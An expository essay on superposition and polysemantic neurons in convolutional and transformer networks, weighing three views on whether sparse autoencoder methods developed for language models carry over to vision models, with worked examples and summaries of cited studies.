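# Superposition in vision and language networks, and whether sparse dictionary methods carry over between them

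## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders in the two kinds of network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes, and how, from its weights and internal activity. Much of the early work was on convolutional networks, which recognise images, but most now concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In both kinds of network, researchers have repeatedly found single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate these features. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models and now also use it on vision networks, but they disagree about how well it carries over.

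### Neurons, channels and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network produces lists of numbers called activation vectors, and a neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. What a neuron corresponds to depends on the architecture.

A convolutional layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each position in the image, by sliding a set of small filters across the output of the layer below. Each filter computes a weighted sum using the same weights at every position. The layer then applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The output of a single filter over the whole grid is a channel. A "curve-detecting neuron" in such a network is therefore a channel, and it has a separate activation at every position. A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid has 512 neurons and produces 196 activation vectors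 per image.

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. Inside a feed-forward layer, one set of weights maps the vector to a larger number of hidden units, an activation function acts on each unit, and another set of weights maps the result back to the original size. Those hidden units are the transformer's neurons. A hidden unit is much like a channel because the layer uses the same weights at every token, so each unit is a single detector that produces a value at every position.

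No activation function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream one by one, so nothing in the architecture makes a coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings. Multiplying the vectors by a random invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the weights that follow gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. Channels and hidden units, unlike the residual stream, have what the paper calls a privileged basis, meaning coordinates that the architecture singles out. The paper typically uses "neuron" only for coordinates in a privileged basis.

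Much of the work on language models decomposes the residual stream rather than the neurons, which complicates comparisons between the two kinds of network. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for instance, studies the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, partly because it is smaller than the feed-forward layer and so takes less computation to study. Such results describe a rather different space from the channels of a convolutional layer.

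### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: a curve at one angle, say, or text in Hebrew. The definition is looser than one would like. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, as properties that humans can understand, or as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the large-network definition in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. The mathematics needs something more specific, namely that each feature has a direction in activation space. If feature *i* is present with strength *f*ᵢ and has direction *w*ᵢ, the activation vector is

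*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from each kind of network. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

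Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. A layer with *m* neurons has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *m*. The layer can therefore store far more than *m* features, with some interference between them. If it does, some neurons must be polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons.

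Polysemanticity does not imply superposition, though according to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, researchers and grantmakers often mistakenly assume it does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two features each align with a separate neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, however, and rotating them back recovers both features completely.

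Bricken and colleagues describe a stranger case, a model with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The data contain four mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must split its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

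According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition and how much from causes like these. Neurons are also sometimes more useful than the examples suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the feed-forward neurons of language models are as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders.

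### Three features in two dimensions

A simple example of superposition represents three features in two dimensions, one more feature than there are dimensions. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows start from a common point, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's arrow gives the reading for that feature. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −0.5, which is the interference between their features. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

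| Features active, each at strength 1 | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the decoder recovers it perfectly. When two are active, it recovers each at half its true strength. A better decoder could correct this, because any point between two arrows corresponds to only one mixture of them. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

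So the scheme works only if features are rarely active at the same time. If each is active on one input in ten, independently of the others, exactly one is active on 24.3% of inputs and two or more on 2.8%, so clean readings outnumber spoiled ones by nearly nine to one. The ratio rises to about 99 to one if each feature is active on one input in a hundred. If each is active on half the inputs, spoiled readings outnumber clean ones.

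The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Shi and colleagues show this with two on-off features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. The best linear readout captures half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU captures nearly all the variance as the features become rare.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such an arrangement. Their toy model compresses a vector of artificial features *f* into a shorter vector *h* = *Wf* and then computes a reconstruction of *f*, ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *W*ᵀ is the transpose of *W* and *b* is a bias. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, with more weight on features the experimenters have labelled important.

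With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained model stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five in a pentagon. In a smaller model with one more feature than dimensions, superposition appears abruptly as sparsity increases. Without the ReLU, the model stores only as many features as it has dimensions at any level of sparsity.

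The loss explains why. Storing another feature reduces the loss, but overlap with the features already there increases it. In the linear model, the increase always outweighs the reduction. With a ReLU and only one feature active at a time, negative overlap does not increase the loss, and a negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps, such as those between neighbours in the pentagon.

The toy model's assumption that features are sparse is plausible for both images and text. Elhage and colleagues note that most positions in an image contain no curve or dog's head, and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. But they also call it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks. The toy features are independent of one another, whereas real features can be correlated, as whiskers and fur tend to be. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026)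 object that most work on superposition has studied only idealised, uncorrelated features.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the compression. It takes an activation vector *h*, spreads it over a larger set of units, and rebuilds *h* from the few that are active. These units are latents, a word that leaves open whether they match features of the network. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set it out (with different letters), the encoder and decoder are

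*z* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *c*) + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *z* lists the activations of the latents, *E* and *D* are matrices, and *b* and *c* are biases. Each column of *D* is the direction that one latent contributes, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. The autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by shrinking *z* and lengthening the columns of *D* to match, so Templeton and colleagues multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

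The aim is to control L0, the average number of latents active on one input position. The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute because it also shrinks the activations of latents that should be on. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

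A low L0 and a small error are not goals in themselves. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be of no interest, because it would have a separate latent for every possible vector.

The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the layer. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256 on a layer of 512 neurons, giving 512 to 131,072 latents, and did most of their analysis at a factor of 8.

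Large dictionaries tend to contain many dead latents, in practice those that have not activated once in ten million tokens. In dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found about 2% of latents dead when there were one million and 65% when there were 34 million. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

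Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a dictionary eight times as large, three latents respond to it: one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Splitting is often harmless and sometimes informative, but it makes the number of latents a poor guide to the number of features.

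Feature absorption is more troublesome. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S but does not activate on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" represents the starts-with-S direction instead. The sparsity penalty favors this because only one latent has to be active rather than two. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the starts-with-S latent would never notice the tokens it misses.

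Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions, so superposition was not the cause. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one fired only alongside another, absorption appeared. They also found it in every one of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. A later design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Shi and colleagues report that it cut absorption on a first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. The argument is not specific to text, since image models also deal with hierarchies such as terriers and dogs.

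### From visual cortex to language models and back

The idea behind sparse dictionary methods came from research on vision. Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding as a model of the visual cortex. Their 1997 paper described small patches of natural images as sums of a few elements from an overcomplete dictionary, one with more elements than the patch has dimensions. The elements their method learned resembled the edge-like patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats the search for features in a language model as the same mathematical problem.

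Language researchers first applied sparse coding to word embeddings, where it could split the vector of an ambiguous word into the word's different senses. They then applied it to the layers of transformers, and the sparse autoencoders of 2023 followed.

Bricken and colleagues also tried the classical algorithms, but settled on an autoencoder for two reasons. It scales to billions of data points, and it is a weak method, which they considered an advantage. An iterative solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an autoencoder's encoder does about as much computation as a single layer. Researchers have since taken the autoencoders back to networks that process images.

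A sparse dictionary of network activations has to meet a stronger requirement than Olshausen and Field's original dictionary, which only had to describe images well. Its directions are supposed to be ones that the network itself uses, and Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction does not establish this.

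## Three views on whether the method carries over

There are roughly three views on whether sparse autoencoders carry over from language to vision. The first is that superposition is the same problem in every network, so the same method should work. The second is that the method has to fit the representations, and that image networks require changes to it. The third, sceptical view is that nobody has yet shown that the method finds real features in any network, so questions about transfer are premature. Few of the papers below argue about transfer directly. Most make a narrower claim about one network or one method, and the three views extend those claims to transfer.

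### One cause, one cure

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, all of which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which they named universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate possibilities, where only some lessons transfer.

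"Zoom In" acknowledges that its evidence for universality is anecdotal: a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, that appeared in several image classifiers. These were all convolutional networks trained on photographs, so extending the claim to language models goes well beyond the evidence. But the view that one method can address superposition in both kinds of network doesn't strictly need universality; it needs superposition to have the same cause in both. Two networks could have no features in common and still both store more features than they have neurons.

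Olah and colleagues found a hint of superposition in InceptionV1. A layer in the middle of the network has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network already had a clean car neuron, difficulty telling cars from dogs can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

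Elhage and colleagues made this into a general argument with their toy model. The argument has four premises: features are directions, they outnumber the dimensions, they are rarely active, and the model has a nonlinearity. None of these is specific to images or words. One argument for the first premise is that a layer is mostly a linear map, so the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step only if the feature lies along a direction. The hope of undoing superposition comes from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a long vector from a few measurements. Recovery is often possible when the vector is sparse, whatever it describes.

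In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find curve detectors that no single neuron had shown, and concluded that the method's promise "isn't limited to language models". Gorton also called the work a very early report and did not try to show that its examples were typical. The training differed slightly from the method used for language models, in that Gorton sampled strong activations more often to save computation, because most positions in a photograph produce weak ones. This change could be seen as a convenience or as a first adaptation to the statistics of images.

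If the single-cure view is right, the amount of superposition should depend on how many features a network has and how sparse they are, not on whether its inputs are pictures or text. Elhage and colleagues note that clean neurons are common in the early layers of InceptionV1 but seem rare in large language models. Under this view, a difference in sparsity or in the number of features could explain why. But unless someone measures sparsity independently, the view can explain almost any difference between two networks after the fact.

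An image network with many sparse features but no superposition would count against the view that sparse dictionary methods carry over from language to vision. So would a plain sparse autoencoder that failed on vision at the same measured sparsity at which it worked on text. Dense visual features would count against the view for a different reason, since there would then be no superposition to undo.

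### Fit the method to the representations

Sparse autoencoders rely on assumptions that *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes as the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a set much larger than the number of dimensions, and any two directions in the set are nearly at right angles. When these assumptions fail, training still produces a dictionary, perhaps even one with low error, but its latents may not match the features. Costa and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the shape of the representations first and then choose a method that suits it. The adaptation view adds that the standard method suits image networks poorly.

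Part of the case is that vision and language models differ in what their tokens represent and in how sparse their activations are. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, treats each as a token, and usually adds a CLS token that summarises the whole image. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They report 300 to 700 active latents per patch token, against 20 to 50 per token for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The layers they studied have only 768 dimensions, so it is hard to call hundreds of active directions sparse. Joseph and colleagues took the gap as a sign of "fundamental differences in the sparsity of vision and language distributions".

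The high L0 (number of active latents per token) that Joseph and colleagues found in vision may partly reflect how they trained their autoencoders, since L0 depends on the penalty as well as on the network. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. With only eight latents active per token, the dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance. The comparison with Joseph and colleagues is rough, because both the network and the autoencoder design differ. But eight is fewer than the figure for GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that visual features are inherently dense.

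Fel and colleagues put more weight on the geometry of the representations. Three of their latents were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch lay at the left, right or bottom of the image. Training also pulled the dictionary's directions closer together than random ones, whereas the linear hypothesis predicts that they will be nearly at right angles. They propose that each token is a sum of a few mixtures, for example rabbit from a mixture of animals, brown from a mixture of colours and fluffy from a mixture of textures. Within a mixture, the weights are non-negative and add up to one. On this view, a concept is a landmark point or a bounded region around one, so moving further in one direction does not strengthen the concept indefinitely.

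Fel and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the architecture. An attention head outputs an average of vectors with this kind of weights, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. They describe their experiments as "compatible evidence, not proof". The architectural argument also implies more than the adaptation view claims. Attention works the same way in language transformers, and the convolutional network InceptionV1 has no attention, so if the argument is right, it separates transformers from convolutional networks rather than images from text.

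A similar point applies to hierarchies, which occur in text as well as images. Costa and colleagues consider features arranged in levels, where directions on different levels are at right angles but directions on the same level may overlap. Their encoder picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. When they trained autoencoders on image and caption vectors together, the standard designs mostly learned latents for one or the other, while theirs learned more latents that respond to both. They claim only that their design suits this structure, not that it is better in general.

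Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) state the adaptation view most bluntly in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, where they write that advances in language "have yet to effectively translate to the visual domain". But the main reason they give is that latents are hard to label. A latent that responds to dogs might represent dogs, one breed, or something the dog is doing. This problem could arise even if the autoencoder had found exactly the right latents.

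Their remedy keeps the language model's dictionary fixed and retrains the projector, a linear map that carries image vectors into the language model, so that the text autoencoder can reconstruct those vectors. Active latents then match the content of the image roughly three times as often. This result is weak evidence about the features that a vision network forms on its own, because the training moved the image vectors to fit the dictionary. A supporter of the single-cure view might still welcome a text dictionary that describes pictures.

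According to the adaptation view, standard autoencoders will fail on image networks in specific ways, such as breaking up hierarchies, and designs that account for such structure will fix those failures. It would count against this view if retuning the sparsity and dictionary size of standard autoencoders worked just as well. It would also count against the view, though less directly, if the new designs helped language models equally, because they would then be better autoencoders in general and their success would have little to do with the differences between images and text.

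### Test the method before moving it

Sceptics point out that nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so researchers judge a dictionary by scores, such as how well it reconstructs activations or how well a language model can describe its latents. A good score is evidence of real features only if a dictionary that could not have found them does clearly worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that language-model autoencoders with directions frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related failure in which the network itself is random.

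Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data whose true features they knew. They built artificial activations to fit the superposition hypothesis, using 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and target L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

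TopK did better, with 43%, and recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common. The experiment shows that a mostly wrong dictionary can still reconstruct its inputs reasonably well, but it does not show that recovery is impossible. The test was also crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions.

The worry extends to vision, where Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the usual measures of dictionaries do not correlate with one another or with a test of how well the dictionaries' latents can be explained. They also note that sparsity, nearly orthogonal directions and a large dictionary are at most necessary for a decomposition into concepts that people understand, so a dictionary can have all three and still lack such concepts.

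In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that two training runs on DINOv2 that differed only in their random starting point agreed on only about half of their concepts. They try to fix this by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so they are adapters as much as sceptics. A stricter sceptic would answer that stability doesn't show a dictionary is correct, since a constraint can make two runs agree on the same wrong one.

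If the sceptics are right, neither good nor bad scores on images show whether the method has transferred. They would expect random controls to come close to trained dictionaries on image networks too. The strongest evidence against their view would be a trained dictionary that recovered independently known features where the controls did not. Vision may be a better place to run this test than language, because few features of language models are as well supported as curve detectors are in vision. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for their account of curve detectors, including that a detector with hand-written weights behaved much like the original.

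Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a different reply. Suppose that a feature such as temperature lies along a curve. Several latents can cover the curve, each responding to one stretch, and many ways of dividing it are equally good. Training runs with different seeds may then produce different latents without either being wrong. Changing a single latent may also push the activation off the curve, which would explain why such interventions often work poorly. This is a good explanation of why seeds differ, but it is less obvious how curvature would allow random directions to score almost as well as learned ones.

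The reply also weakens the adaptation view. Bhalla and colleagues found curved features in a language model, Llama 3.1, so such features can't be what distinguishes images from text.

### Where the views part

The first question is whether convolutional networks and language transformers both use superposition. The single-cure view requires that both do, while the adaptation view could still be right if only one does. Sceptics will want evidence that does not come from a sparse autoencoder, since they think a large dictionary is weak evidence of how many features a network has.

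The dispute over whether the training recipe carries over is mainly between the single-cure and adaptation views, and it depends on what counts as a change. Everyone expects to retune the penalty and the dictionary size. Needing a new kind of encoder, or a restriction on where the directions may lie, is a substantial change that would support the adaptation view.

Even if vision dictionaries pass the tests that researchers use for language, this means little to a sceptic unless random controls do worse on the same tests.

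Under the universality hypothesis, different networks should yield at least some of the same features. Agreement between separately trained networks would count against the idea that dictionaries are accidents of training. However, two dictionaries can agree because they describe the same images, even if the networks compute different things.

Finally, features may not be single directions. Whether they are affects how to interpret the other views, and especially how to compare networks. If many features are curves or regions, two dictionaries can describe the same features even when their individual latents don't match.

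## Do convolutional networks and language transformers both use superposition?

Probably both do, but the evidence is better for language transformers, and most of it concerns their early layers and their output. Research on both kinds of network started with polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that such neurons are not enough to prove superposition, because polysemanticity can be shown in a single neuron while superposition is a property of a whole layer. Showing superposition conclusively means identifying more features than the layer has neurons, which few studies have come close to doing.

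### Mixed neurons in image classifiers

Polysemantic neurons first attracted attention in image classifiers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest example to the supplement of a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. The idea spread in 2017 through an article on feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. One neuron in that article responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

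In 2020, Olah and colleagues discussed InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, which also responds to cat legs. Feature visualisation of this neuron produces images containing whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not something halfway between them. This is evidence that the neuron is polysemantic rather than a detector for a shape that cats and cars share. Their argument for superposition rested more on a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over dog neurons. They took this to mean that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

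Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a score for interpretability instead of case studies. They studied a 256-channel layer of a ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They scored each direction in the layer's activation space by how similar the five images that activate it most look. They then clustered the activation vectors and used the cluster centres as candidate directions. The cluster centres scored higher than the channels.

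This is consistent with superposition, but also with features that are merely rotated off the neuron axes. The main comparison used 256 clusters for 256 channels, so it had no more features than neurons. Scores stayed just as high with 512 clusters, which is more suggestive of superposition. But a high score shows only that a direction's top images look alike, and two directions can pick out nearly the same images.

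A control experiment by Klindt and colleagues is more damaging, because cluster centres outperformed channels even in an untrained network. An untrained network has not learned to pack features together, so the gap alone can't be evidence that a trained network has. Training did shift what the directions picked out from low-level properties such as colour towards object classes.

Klindt and colleagues also found more interpretable directions in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques and in brain scans of eight people. These results deserve less weight. The scans measure small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons, so they would mix signals even if each neuron responded to only one feature. The macaque datasets cover 449 recording sites and 159 neurons, which is too small a sample of those areas to show whether features outnumber neurons there.

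### Mixed neurons in language models

A 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, cited in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a feature from the activations of at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, this method finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature.

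Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different on their own. The probe had to tell each compound from word pairs that contained only one of its words. For every compound, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. But on a much larger sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. Someone who read only the 20 examples that activated one of these neurons most strongly would have missed most of its behaviour.

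Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed. This worked because each neuron also responds to many other phrases, but these mostly differ from neuron to neuron. The result goes further than the cat-and-car neuron because it shows how a later layer could recover a clean feature from several mixed neurons.

One would also expect superposition to work well for compound words. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between overlapping features. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network has to identify which. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network has to distinguish this from one feature at double strength, which is much harder. Sparse features rarely occur together, and two different two-word compounds can't end at the same token, so simultaneous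 interference never arises between them.

The weights provide some independent support. In an idealised model of compound-word detection, neurons in superposition have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the feed-forward layers.

Also in 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents in a small language model and found the latents much easier to interpret. Most of their dictionaries had more latents than the layer had neurons, but feature splitting makes the number of latents a poor count of features. The untrained control is a problem here too, because according to Klindt and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues also found that some directions in an untrained model were more interpretable than its neurons.

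Later work has not settled the matter. Templeton and colleagues scaled the autoencoders up to Claude 3 Sonnet, but they assumed the superposition hypothesis rather than testing it against alternatives. Arora and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents. This does not show that the neurons are equally readable, but it makes the case against them look weaker than it did in the 2023 comparison. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) lists superposition among its assumptions and calls them "testable rather than provable in general".

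The best evidence that does not depend on an autoencoder may come from the output of language models. A model has to score every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, from a vector with far fewer dimensions, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles. If the directions spread out evenly in *m* dimensions, their squared overlaps average 1/*m*, and a toy model by Liu and colleagues predicts that the loss falls in proportion to 1/*m*. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of open language models and found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1.

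The fit treats each token as one feature and does not describe the layers in between. But the list of features is known in advance, which is rare in this field. The same argument does not work for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which scores only ten classes.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Researchers still often infer superposition from polysemantic neurons. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in a vision-language model that responds to circles, squares, pink and red, and takes this as "validating the presence of superposition". But at least three other causes could produce such a neuron.

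Rotation, as in the earlier 45-degree example, is the simplest of them. We would expect it in the residual stream, but would be more surprised to find it in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, where features that share a unit also share its activation function and interfere with each other.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether features tend to align with neurons. For each compound word, they compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best coordinates after multiplying the activations by a random matrix. The neurons predicted the compounds better, which would not happen if features pointed in arbitrary directions.

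The test rules out an arbitrary rotation but not a mild one. Suppose a layer stores its features in orthogonal pairs, with both features in a pair at 45 degrees to the same two neurons. Every neuron would then be polysemantic, even though no features are in superposition. In a space with thousands of dimensions, each neuron would still track its two features far better than a random direction would.

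The argument also requires features to outnumber neurons. Gurnee and colleagues consider this evident from how much language models know. They suggest that GPT-3 probably knows about more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). This is plausible, but it is only an estimate. A network might also represent many people by combining a smaller number of features, such as names, nationalities and professions. The experiments covered a little over 100 features, in layers with about 2,000 neurons or more.

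Incidental polysemanticity is harder to rule out. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They found that random starting weights sometimes cause several features to share a neuron, and that regularisation or noise during training can then keep them there. They showed this in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

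Chance could also explain why InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs after an earlier layer detects cars cleanly. The layer that mixes them started from its own random weights, so cars and dogs could have come to share neurons by accident and kept sharing them because the overlap did little harm. To distinguish this from superposition, researchers would need to count the features in that layer or test whether the mixing disappears in a wider version of the network.

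The closest study to such an experiment is a 2026 one by Kong and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues' survey also covers. They split neurons into several smaller ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. On artificial logic tasks, the networks became less polysemantic and more accurate, and the gains were largest where the most features had to share neurons. Convolutional networks also improved. These results would be expected if sharing neurons hurts performance. However, the change also altered how the weights were distributed, and splitting neurons at random worked nearly as well.

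Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a third cause. Marshall and Kirchner found that it makes neurons polysemantic, because a network that can lose any neuron does better if it stores each feature in several. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with increasing dropout, and their estimate of the number of features fell by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies take up room that other features could have used. If so, polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls, and the number of polysemantic neurons is a poor measure of superposition.

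*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that neurons in language models can seem to respond to several concepts because the same word expresses them. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money might only be detecting the word. Overlap statistics can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that the most active neurons in GPT-2 overlap by more than 60% between positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset. Since both kinds of review are about films, much of that overlap could come from features they share.

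Combinations of neurons that each represent a single feature can also look like superposition. A probe for living female footballers might do badly with one neuron and well with three. The three neurons could be polysemantic, or they could separately represent being alive, being female and playing football. Gurnee and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. For a category made up of alternatives, such as athletes in different sports, they can check whether only one of the neurons is active at a time, but this check does not help when a feature requires several properties at once.

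### An entropy measure of superposition

Counting mixed neurons does not settle the question, so Bereska and colleagues tried to count features instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, add up each latent's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share *p*ᵢ, and the shares add up to one. The measure is then

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

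*F* = exp(*H*(*p*))

ψ = *F*/*N*

Here *H* is the Shannon entropy of the shares, *F* is the number of "effective features" and *N* is the dimension of the layer. A value of ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and its autoencoder has six active latents, two with a share of 0.25 and four with a share of 0.125. The entropy is 2 × 0.25 × ln 4 + 4 × 0.125 × ln 8, or about 1.73. *F* is then about 5.7 and ψ about 1.4. If all six latents had equal shares, *F* would be exactly 6; uneven shares lower it.

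Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the number of neurons that the layer would need to avoid interference. They justify this with Shannon's source coding theorem, but that theorem is about message length, not layer width. A safer reading is that *F* is the number of equally used latents that would have the same entropy. Whether each of these latents is a feature that needs its own neuron depends on the autoencoder.

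The worked example shows how much the result can depend on the dictionary:

| Latents in the dictionary | *F* | ψ for *N* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Each of the six split into two equally used latents | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| The original six, plus 100 rare latents that together have 1% of the activation | 6.2 | 1.5 |

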